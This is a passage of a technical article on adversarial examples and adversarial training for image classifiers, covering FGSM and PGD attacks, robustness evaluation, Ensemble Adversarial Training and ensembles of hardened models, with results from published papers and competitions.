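# Ensemble adversarial training and the problem of diversity among hardened models

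## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and ensembles

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm alters the inputs to make the classifier mislabel them, and the classifier learns to label the altered inputs correctly. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, called its members, into one. Averaging several models usually raises ordinary accuracy because separate models make somewhat different mistakes. Whether an ensemble of adversarially trained models also gives more protection against attacks depends on how different its members' mistakes remain when an attacker causes them deliberately. Researchers have studied this mostly with image classifiers, using public datasets such as MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in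 a thousand classes).

### Perturbations and their limits

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. More importantly for ensembles, they found that the same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data.

The altered image is an adversarial example. Take an image $x$ with true label $y$ and a classifier $f$ that gets it right. An adversarial example is an input $x+\delta$ such that $f(x+\delta)\neq y$ and $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation limit, the largest change the attacker may make, and it has no meaning without a measure of size. Two measures dominate:

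- The ℓ∞ norm, $\max_i|\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may alter every pixel, each by at most $\varepsilon$.
- The ℓ2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$, is ordinary Euclidean length. The attacker has one total budget and can spread it thinly or spend it on a few pixels.

Pixel values conventionally run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed 186 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench at the customary limits: ℓ∞ 8/255 or ℓ2 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and ℓ∞ 4/255 on ImageNet. The two CIFAR-10 limits are not interchangeable, because changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Neither norm measures what a person would notice. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues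 (2017) adopt the ℓ∞ limit but acknowledge that robustness to changes within it is not the end goal of secure machine learning.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain why such small changes suffice, starting with a linear model that multiplies an input by a weight vector $w$. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the output by $w^\top\delta$. If the attacker moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the shift is $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

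### One gradient step or many

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), follows directly from that argument:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters and $L$ the loss, which grows as the model's prediction gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss would respond to a small increase in each pixel. FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. It is a single-step attack because it computes the gradient only once.

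Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard iterative attack. It takes many smaller steps and measures the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit. It then changes each pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. If this takes the perturbation outside the limit, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings it back. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the projection clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Under ℓ2, the attack steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks $\delta$ to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer.

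Repeating the gradient step makes an attack stronger because a gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computed it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran attacks of different strengths on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with perturbations limited to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

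### Training as a min–max problem

Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss. In the outer problem, the trainer looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the current model, replaces the images with their perturbed versions, and takes an ordinary training step on those. The attack procedure and the model it runs on together form the attack generator. A model trained this way is called a hardened model.

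No practical attack solves the inner problem exactly. Training lowers the loss on the perturbations that the attack finds, but this does not guarantee robustness to worse ones that it missed. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at a large perturbation limit, the network fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. At small limits the loss is often close to linear, and FGSM then works reasonably well. The parameters being trained also shape the gradients that the attack follows, so the training loss can fall either because the model has become robust or because the attack has become weaker. Tramèr and colleagues showed that single-step training can lower the loss by weakening the attack.

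The usual advice is to train against a strong iterative attack. Seven PGD steps add seven forward and backward passes to every training step, so each step takes roughly eight times as much computation, and an ensemble multiplies that by its number of members. Hardening also lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel found an average loss of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

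### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD need the target's gradients, which an attacker can compute only with access to its parameters. Attackers with this access can mount white-box attacks, while others are limited to black-box attacks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defends the strong assumption of white-box access on the grounds that it tests a system against a worst-case adversary.

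Some black-box attackers query the target model and work from the scores or labels it returns. Others build a substitute model without querying the target, run a white-box attack on the substitute, and submit the result to the target. An adversarial example transfers when it is made on one model and also succeeds against another.

An attack that fools the model it was built on more often can fool other models less often. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50, a common image network, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and a different network, Inception-v3, on 32.8%. A ten-step version of FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% but Inception-v3 on only 17.7%. The plain iterative attack seems to exploit details peculiar to the model under attack. Some iterative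 attacks do transfer well. In the same comparison, a later variant called GRA fooled the ResNet-50 on 97.5% of images and Inception-v3 on 81.9%.

### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. It is an upper bound on the model's true robustness at that limit, since a better attack can only lower the measured share.

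The bound can be very loose when a model has gradient masking, a defect in which its gradients mislead the attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies very confident outputs as one common cause. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the logits are large, the probability of the true class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. One CIFAR-10 model had 81.30% clean accuracy and 79.67% accuracy under an attack that used this loss. An attack whose loss ignores the scale of the logits reduced its accuracy to 41.16%.

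Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list signs that a defence is probably masking its gradients. These include a single-step attack beating an iterative one and a black-box attack beating a white-box one. They examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

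Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to tune an attack by hand for each defence. It runs four attacks:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far;
- the same procedure with the scale-free loss, aimed in turn at nine likely wrong classes;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
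- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores and no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail on it. On 49 published models with deterministic outputs, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in every case but one, by more than ten percentage points for 13 models and more than thirty for eight. The robust accuracy of the hardened CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, while that of another defence fell from 31.4% to zero.

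AutoAttack remains the standard tool at RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's ℓ∞ survey has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, recommend it as a minimum test. NIST also asks for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs for the particular defence. Ensembles need adaptive attacks because the rule for combining their members' outputs is another possible source of unreliable gradients.

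### Combining predictions and attacking the combination

Suppose an ensemble has $M$ members, and member $m$ produces logits $z_m(x)$ and probabilities $p_m(x)$. Three rules for combining their predictions are common. The first averages the probabilities, $\bar p(x)=\frac1M\sum_m p_m(x)$, and picks the class with the highest mean. The second averages the logits, which amounts to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities, so a single member that assigns a class a probability near zero can nearly rule it out. The third is a majority vote, which counts each member's top class regardless of its probability.

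A white-box attacker treats the whole ensemble as one large network and differentiates through the combining rule. With mean probabilities and the cross-entropy loss, the gradient works out as a weighted sum of the members' own gradients:

$$\nabla_x\big(-\log\bar p_y\big)=\sum_m w_m\,\nabla_x L_m,\qquad w_m=\frac{p_{m,y}}{\sum_j p_{j,y}}$$

Here $L_m=-\log p_{m,y}$ is the loss of member $m$ alone. The weight is largest for members that still assign high probability to the true class, so PGD concentrates on the members it has not yet fooled. However, a member so confident that its gradient has rounded to zero also receives nearly all the weight. The attack then stalls, which can make a non-robust ensemble appear robust.

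When an ensemble averages its members' logits, the attacker gets a plain average of their logit gradients, in which members with larger logits tend to count for more. Voting gives no useful gradient, because the count stays constant until a member changes its prediction. This stops naive attacks but few others, since Athalye and colleagues get around such steps by running the real computation in the forward pass and using a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. For a vote, the mean probability is a natural approximation.

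### Three meanings of "ensemble"

Papers on adversarial training use the word for quite different arrangements, and a result about one need not carry over to another.

Ensemble Adversarial Training is Tramèr and colleagues' name for a method of training a single model in which some of the training attacks come from other, fixed models. "Ensemble" refers to the models that generate the attacks, and only the trained model makes predictions at test time.

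In an ensemble of separately hardened models, each member is trained on its own min–max problem, against attacks on itself. A rule combines the members' outputs only at test time, so no member has trained on an attack aimed at the whole ensemble.

In joint adversarial training the group is a single model from the start. With $F$ as the combined prediction and $\ell$ as the loss on it, the problem becomes

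$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(F(x+\delta;\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M),y\big)\Big]$$

The attack targets the ensemble's combined output, and each training step updates every member. Because the loss depends only on the combined output, one member may in principle stay weak where another is strong.

### When a second member helps

An ensemble that averages the probabilities of two members fails whenever a perturbation makes both rank the same wrong class first. Such agreement is common. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a deep network with a much simpler classifier on adversarial examples made for the deep one, and when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. They also trained twelve MNIST networks from different random starting points, without hardening them, and averaged their outputs. Attacks on the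 whole ensemble produced a 91.1% error rate. Attacks on just one member still produced 87.9%, so the other eleven gave almost no protection.

Hardened models do better than that, but they also share failures. Mądry and colleagues attacked their hardened CIFAR-10 network with examples made on two other copies of it. Seven-step PGD examples from an undefended copy lowered its accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.0%, but those from an independently hardened copy lowered it to 64.2%. A direct white-box attack with the same number of steps lowered it to 50.0%, so the examples from the hardened copy did more than half as much damage as the direct attack.

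Some sharing may be unavoidable. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) contains a theorem about images from a generative model, a function that turns random numbers into pictures. Take two classifiers that disagree on at most a share $\kappa$ of these images, and suppose that no class covers more than about half of them. The probability that one perturbation of ℓ2 length at most $\eta$ changes both predictions is then at least

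$$1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2}-2\kappa$$

where $\omega$ describes how far a small change in the random numbers can move the picture. The corresponding bound for a single classifier lacks only the $2\kappa$, so two accurate classifiers are nearly as exposed together as one is alone. For very small $\eta$, however, the expression falls below zero and proves nothing, which leaves room for diversity at small perturbation limits.

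A second hardened member can help an ensemble only if the perturbations that fool the first do not also fool it. Even then, the ensemble may not improve. If a perturbation lowers one member's probability for the true class to 0.05 and leaves the other's at 0.70, the mean is 0.375, so in a two-class problem the ensemble is wrong although one member was right.

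## Training one model on attacks made with other models

Ensemble Adversarial Training trains one model on attacks made with other models, which make no predictions at test time. Tramèr and colleagues designed it to fix a failure of single-step adversarial training, in which a network lowers its training loss by making the attack weaker and gains little robustness.

### How a network weakens its own training attacks

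Single-step training replaces the inner maximisation of the min–max problem with one gradient step. With FGSM as the attack, the trainer minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta,\ x+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)),\ y\big)\Big]$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear here twice, once in the classifier and once in the gradient that produces the perturbation. A flexible enough network can therefore bring this loss close to zero in two very different ways:

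- It becomes robust. No perturbation within the limit raises the loss much, so the single-step loss and the true maximum are both close to zero.
- Its gradient becomes misleading. The loss surface curves sharply right beside each image, so the gradient there gives little information about where the loss is high. The single-step loss is close to zero, but other perturbations within the limit still produce a high loss.

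A robust network and a network that produces weak FGSM examples are both global minima of the training problem, and the loss does not favour the robust one. Tramèr and colleagues call the second minimum degenerate. It goes further than ordinary overfitting to the training attack, because a network that had only memorised how to resist FGSM would still produce FGSM examples that fool other networks. A network at the degenerate minimum produces examples that are weak against other networks too.

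Tramèr and colleagues looked for this effect in a publicly available Inception v3 network that had gone through single-step training on ImageNet. They used Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class the network considers least likely. On an undefended Inception v3, the perturbations from Step-LL and from a multi-step attack had an average cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. On the hardened network it was 0.02. The first figure is well above chance, since two random directions in an image with some 268,000 values typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.002. The single step was also weaker relative to a strong iterative attack, producing 19% of that attack's loss on the undefended network and 7% on the hardened one.

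If the trouble is sharp curvature right beside the image, a small random move should be enough to escape it. The random-start single-step attack first takes a random step of size $\alpha$ and only then computes the gradient:

$$x'=x+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\mathcal N(0,I)\big),\qquad x^{\text{adv}}=x'+(\varepsilon-\alpha)\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y)\big)$$

The formula shows the FGSM version. The Step-LL version moves towards the least likely class instead. With $\varepsilon=16/256$ and half of that used for the random step, the error of the hardened Inception v3 rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. The error of the undefended network also rose, from 69.6% to 80.0%, so ordinary networks have some of the same roughness. A two-step iterative attack, whose first step follows the gradient at the original image, produced 58.3% error on the hardened Inception v3, so a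 random direction was a better first step for this network than its own gradient. The effect was weaker in a hardened Inception ResNet v2, a larger network, where two gradient steps produced more error (41.6%) than the attack with a random start (37.5%).

Transfer attacks exposed the same defect. The hardened Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of clean images, 26.6% of white-box Step-LL examples, and 36.3% of Step-LL examples made on an undefended Inception v4. Athalye and colleagues later listed a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one among the warning signs of gradient masking. Examples made on the hardened Inception v3 also transferred less well to Inception v4, producing 31.1% error, compared with 39.2% for examples made on the undefended Inception v3.

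On MNIST, one of four network designs largely escaped the problem. Its first layer uses dropout, which randomly removes some input pixels during training and so varies the attacks much as a random start would. After FGSM training, it had 11.6% error under FGSM and 11.1% under FGSM with a random start. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the dropout layer and trained again, the errors were 4.3% and 40.6%. They did not adopt dropout as a fix because it slowed training, gave the other MNIST designs only marginal gains, and was known to reduce accuracy on ImageNet. Training on the random-start attack itself did not work either. An MNIST network trained that way reached over 90% accuracy against that attack, but only 18.0% against twenty steps of PGD.

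### Fixed sources for the attacks

Ensemble Adversarial Training takes many of the perturbations from networks that the training cannot change. It proceeds as follows:

1. Take a few networks that have already been trained and freeze their parameters.
2. For each batch of images, pick an attack source at random: either the network in training or one of the frozen ones.
3. Use that source to make Step-LL perturbations for half of the images in the batch, and leave the other half clean.
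4. Update the network in training on the whole batch.

When the source is frozen, the perturbation no longer depends on $\theta$, so the network can lower its loss on those images only by classifying them correctly. DVERGE, a later method for ensembles that combine predictions, builds on this idea by training each member on attacks made with the others.

The extra computation per batch can be small because the gradients of a frozen network never change, so a trainer can compute them once for the whole training set. With $n$ sources in all, only about one batch in $n$ then needs a fresh attack. However, Inception v3 took 280 passes through ImageNet to converge, compared with the 187 that earlier work had reported for ordinary single-step training. Tramèr and colleagues attributed this to harder examples and smaller batches.

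Tramèr and colleagues trained three networks on ImageNet. The first, an Inception v3, trained on attacks made with itself, a frozen Inception v3 and a frozen 50-layer ResNet. The second, also an Inception v3, used the same sources plus a frozen Inception ResNet v2. The third, an Inception ResNet v2, used itself and frozen copies of Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2. To test the networks, they made five kinds of attack with each of three networks not used in training, and with those three combined. The last column of the table gives the highest error that any of these twenty attacks caused.

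| Network and training | Clean error | White-box Step-LL error | Worst transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, its own attacks only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, three sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, four sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, its own attacks only | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
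| Inception ResNet v2, three sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Fixed sources lowered the worst transfer error by about seven percentage points for both designs and slightly raised the error on clean images. The strongest attacks in the suite were all versions of FGSM. Iterative attacks transferred less well, and attacks made with the three held-out networks combined were no stronger than attacks made with each alone. The figures in the last column therefore depend on how well attackers could make iterative attacks transfer in 2017.

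### Decoupling or diversity

The method decouples the perturbations from the network in training and makes them more varied. Tramèr and colleagues credit most of the benefit to decoupling, and the table supports this. Going from one source to three lowered the worst transfer error from 40.8% to 34.0%. Adding a fourth lowered it only to 33.4%, a difference too small to separate from sampling error on 10,000 test images. The white-box single-step error rose from 30.0% to 43.3% with the fourth source, because the network's own attacks now made up a quarter of the perturbed images instead of a third.

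The MNIST experiments come closer to separating the effects of decoupling and variety, since they include networks trained with a single frozen source of the same design. For one design, this cut the worst transfer error from 10.8% to 6.6%, and using three frozen sources of different designs cut it to 6.5%. For another, the error fell from 29.3% to 17.2% with one frozen source and to 14.5% with three, so variety sometimes helps. A fully connected network started at 32.5% and got worse with one frozen source (38.6%) but slightly better with three (29.8%). Tramèr and colleagues had found this design close to linear and so less prone to the degenerate minimum, which would give decoupling less to fix.

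Fixed sources also made the gradients more informative. Step-LL reached 13% of the strong attack's loss on the Inception v3 trained with three sources and 18% on the one trained with four, compared with 7% after ordinary single-step training and 19% with no defence. Two gradient steps again beat the random start. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, therefore judge that training on attacks from several models largely overcomes gradient masking.

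Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how much room an attacker has around an image, by counting mutually perpendicular perturbations that all fool the network. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss. To a linear approximation, a perturbation $r$ raises the loss by $g^\top r$. FGSM achieves the largest possible value, $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. Their construction gives $k$ perpendicular perturbations that each change every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ and on average achieve

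$$\mathbb{E}\big[g^\top r_i\big]=\frac{\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1}{\sqrt k}$$

The construction starts from a regular Hadamard matrix, a $k\times k$ grid of plus and minus ones whose rows are perpendicular and each sum to $\sqrt k$. Each perturbation repeats one row along the whole length of the image, with each entry multiplied by the sign of the gradient at that position and the result scaled by $\varepsilon$. A random shuffle of the positions spreads the large gradient values evenly. With $k=100$, each perturbation moves 55% of the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss and 45% in the opposite direction. No set of $k$ perpendicular sign patterns can all match the sign of the gradient at more positions than this.

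The search covered 500 correctly classified images, with up to 100 directions per image. The undefended Inception v3 had more than 50 adversarial directions for 30% of the images. In the network trained only on its own attacks, at perturbation limits of 10 pixel steps or more, about 80% of the images had none and most of the rest had at least 90. The apparent safety of that 80% is doubtful, because the search follows the gradient and this network's gradient is misleading. After Ensemble Adversarial Training with three sources, only a small share of images had many adversarial directions. That count also relies on the gradient, but the gradient was more reliable after this training.

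### White-box iterative attacks

A gradient that reflects the loss more accurately also helps the attacker. Ensemble Adversarial Training still makes every training perturbation with one gradient step, and the perturbations made with the frozen networks exploit those networks' weaknesses. Training never searches, over many steps, for the worst perturbation of the current network, as a white-box iterative attacker does. Tramèr and colleagues reported that under such attacks, and under the random-start attack, their networks had error rates similar to those of the ordinary hardened Inception v3. They did not consider this a serious failure, since their aim was robustness to black-box attackers, who benefit from iterative attacks only as far as these transfer.

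Later measurements found little remaining protection. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) tested several Inception v3 networks with white-box attacks of up to 16/255 that aimed at a particular wrong class. The network from Ensemble Adversarial Training had 1.3% accuracy, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network and 1.5% for one trained with ordinary single-step adversarial training. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), DeepFool, an iterative attack that searches for a small perturbation, reduced the released model's accuracy to 1.84%.

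Training on iterative attacks did not easily solve the problem on ImageNet at that limit. Kannan and colleagues also trained an Inception v3 on a mix of PGD and clean examples, using 53 machines for about six days, and its accuracy under attack was only 3.9%. Still, training on iterative attacks was the right direction. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compares eight ImageNet models, including one from Ensemble Adversarial Training. A model trained with PGD that also removes noise from its internal features was clearly the most robust to white-box attacks.

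### A bound for unseen attacks

Tramèr and colleagues hoped that robustness to attacks from a few fixed networks would carry over to attacks from others. To say when it should, they adapted a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models that meet different data at test time than in training. Suppose the $N$ training examples come in equal shares from $k$ attack distributions $\mathcal A_1,\dots,\mathcal A_k$, and let $\mathcal A^*$ be the distribution that a future attacker produces. For a classifier $h$, let $\hat R(h)$ be the average loss on the training examples and $R(h,\mathcal A^*)$ the expected loss under the future attack. Then, with probability at least $1-\tau$, every classifier $h$ in the family $\mathcal H$ satisfies

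$$\big|\hat R(h)-R(h,\mathcal A^*)\big|\ \le\ \operatorname{disc}_{\mathcal H}+2\,\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal H)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\tau)}{N}}\right)$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_N$ measures how well the family can fit random labels, and it shrinks as the training set grows. More data does not reduce the discrepancy $\operatorname{disc}_{\mathcal H}$, which is an average over the $k$ training attacks. The discrepancy for one attack is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two agree on that attack's examples and how often they agree on the future attacker's.

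The classifier's loss under a future attack stays close to its training loss if the future attack resembles the training attacks. The theorem does not require the future attack to stay within the ℓ∞ limit. But it gives no reason to expect that resemblance, and Tramèr and colleagues did not estimate the discrepancy for their networks. A flexible family of classifiers may well contain two that agree on one set of perturbed images and disagree on another, in which case the bound is too loose to be useful. The proof also leaves out the clean images and the network's own attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues say it extends easily to both.

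Because the bound uses an average over the attack sources, adding a source tightens it only if that source is closer to the future attack than the existing ones are on average. A source that only adds diversity may loosen it. The theorem is therefore not a general argument for adding sources, which is consistent with how little the fourth one helped.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain ran an independent test in the same year, as a competition at the machine-learning conference NIPS. Under the rules that Kurakin and colleagues describe, participants submitted attacks or defences as programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on images similar to ImageNet's. An attack could not query the defences. The perturbation limit varied at random between 4/255 and 16/255. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks.

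The organisers included the Inception ResNet v2 from Ensemble Adversarial Training as a baseline. In the first development round it came first among 70 submissions, with 95.3% accuracy under attack and 97.9% on clean images, which the organisers had chosen to be easy. Tramèr and colleagues then released the model, so attackers could study its parameters. In the final round it came 56th among 107 defences, with an average accuracy of 77.3% and an accuracy of 1.86% against the most damaging single attack.

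The drop to 1.86% is effectively a white-box result, because entrants could build attacks using the model they were attacking. The winning team made its adversarial examples on eight networks, including all three released ones. The first-round score is closer to a true black-box test, but only against attacks that teams had developed in a month.

Many defences also built on the released models. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the winning entry, which placed a trained denoising network in front of each of four classifiers and averaged their logits. Two of the classifiers came from Ensemble Adversarial Training. The winner scored 95.3% on average but 11.8% against its worst attack. The entry with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, randomly altered each image before passing it to the released Inception ResNet v2. The same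 classifier scored only 1.86% without the random step, so much of the 53.6% is probably due to attackers not having prepared for the combination.

### Stronger transfer attacks

The team behind the winning attack published it as a general method. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argue that a plain iterative attack overfits its source: it climbs into small pockets of high loss that other networks do not share. Their remedy is to let each step depend on the earlier gradients as well as the current one:

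$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_xL(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_xL(x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Dividing by the ℓ1 norm puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. With $\mu=1$, the attack follows the sum of all normalised gradients so far. Successive steps then point in more similar directions, and the perturbation is less likely to get stuck in a local maximum of the loss that is specific to one network.

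Even with momentum, examples made on a single undefended network fooled the hardened Inception ResNet v2 at most 15.7% of the time at a limit of 16/255. Dong and colleagues then attacked several networks at once by averaging their logits. They used four undefended networks and three hardened by Ensemble Adversarial Training, holding out each hardened network in turn as the target and making the examples on the other six. These examples fooled the two hardened Inception v3 networks on 37.6% and 40.3% of images and the hardened Inception ResNet v2 on 23.3%. Without momentum, the rates were 18.6%, 18.7% and 9.9%. Every network classified the clean test images correctly, so these rates exclude ordinary mistakes, unlike the error rates in the ImageNet table.

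Two of the six sources were products of Ensemble Adversarial Training, which may have helped. Kannan and colleagues found direct signs that a hardened model is an effective source of attacks. They made iterative examples on a network trained on multi-step attacks, with an added penalty for giving different logits to clean and perturbed versions of an image. These examples cut the accuracy of Ensemble Adversarial Training's Inception v3 to 47.1%, compared with its previous worst result under transfer of 66.6%. Kannan and colleagues suggest that earlier tests missed this because all their attacks came from networks with at most two-step training. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reduced Kannan and colleagues' own network to 0.1% accuracy at 16/255. That discredits the network as a defence, but the transfer result stands because it depends only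 on how the target responded.

Later attacks transferred even better. One technique randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation, so that the perturbation doesn't depend too closely on exact pixel positions. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), this technique combined with momentum fooled a set of leading competition defences and official baselines 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the competition's winning momentum attack.

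*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) observes that defended networks rely on different regions of an image than undefended ones do. An attack tuned to the regions one network uses may miss those that matter to another. The paper's attack therefore optimizes a single perturbation to work on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Because convolutional networks respond in nearly the same way to small shifts, the attacker can approximate this with little computation by blurring the gradient before each step. Examples made with this method, momentum and random resizing, using only four undefended networks, fooled the three networks from Ensemble Adversarial Training on 84.8%, 82.7% and 78.0% of images. Without the blurring, the rates were 66.0%, 63.3% and 45.9%.

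The released networks remain standard targets for new attacks, as in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025). *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) halved the perturbation limit to 8/255 and made adversarial examples on four small undefended networks, two convolutional and two transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches). For each source network, the attack computes gradients on the original image and on a copy in which noise masks the region most important to that network, then merges the two. It fooled the three released networks on 66.2%, 66.3% and 68.9% of images. It fooled an undefended Inception ResNet v2 on 79.0%, so for that design Ensemble Adversarial Training lowered the success rate of this strong transfer attack by only about ten percentage points.

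## Combining models that were hardened separately

Averaging the outputs of several hardened models, or counting their votes, combines them into an ensemble without further training. Since the members train separately, each can use a different attack generator. One member might train on FGSM, another on PGD and a third on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus a penalty for failing to change the label. Generators can also differ in the model that supplies the gradients, the norm, or the size of the perturbation. A generator can also be a neural network trained to produce attacks. The hope is that members trained on different attacks will have different weaknesses.

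### Members with identical generators

The natural baseline is an ensemble whose members share an architecture and an attack generator and differ only in their random starting weights. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind built one from two wide residual networks for CIFAR-10. They trained each network on clean images and on seven-step attacks against itself, then averaged the two networks' probabilities. Their comparison included a single hardened network, a wider one with about as many parameters as the pair, and a pair that underwent adversarial training jointly.

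The table gives accuracy after 500 attack steps with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. One attack is PGD with the update rule of Adam, a common optimiser. The other attack moves along the sign of the gradient at each step.

| Model | PGD with Adam | Sign-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| One undefended network | 4% | 16% |
| Two undefended networks | 2% | 13% |
| One hardened network | 44% | 46% |
| One hardened network of double size | 47% | 47% |
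| Two networks hardened separately | 47% | 49% |
| Two networks hardened jointly | 52% | 55% |

Adding a second separately hardened network raised accuracy under PGD by three percentage points, as did doubling the size of the single network. Hardening two networks jointly raised it by eight points, with the same structure and number of parameters as the separately hardened pair. Grefenstette and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from hardening the ensemble as one model, and that combining already hardened models contributes little. They compared separate and joint hardening only for pairs of networks with one architecture, but the five-point gap is too large to come from rounding.

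The undefended pair is a warning about short attacks. It still had 38% accuracy after 20 steps of PGD, and 2% after 500.

A jointly hardened ensemble can be strong even when its members are weak. Grefenstette and colleagues took their ensemble of four jointly hardened networks and attacked each member by itself, then the whole:

| Target of the attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
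| Member 1 | 63.8% | 34.4% |
| Member 2 | 79.1% | 43.9% |
| Member 3 | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| Member 4 | 49.0% | 23.7% |
| All four, averaging probabilities | 87.6% | 49.7% |
| All four, averaging logits | 86.4% | 48.7% |

The best member was almost six points less robust than the ensemble, and the worst misclassified half of all clean images. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that each member may be more confident on the images where it is robust, so that its correct answers count for more in the average than its wrong ones. Adding members did not clearly help, since the jointly hardened pair and the jointly hardened four both had 52% accuracy after 20 steps of PGD.

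### Members with different generators

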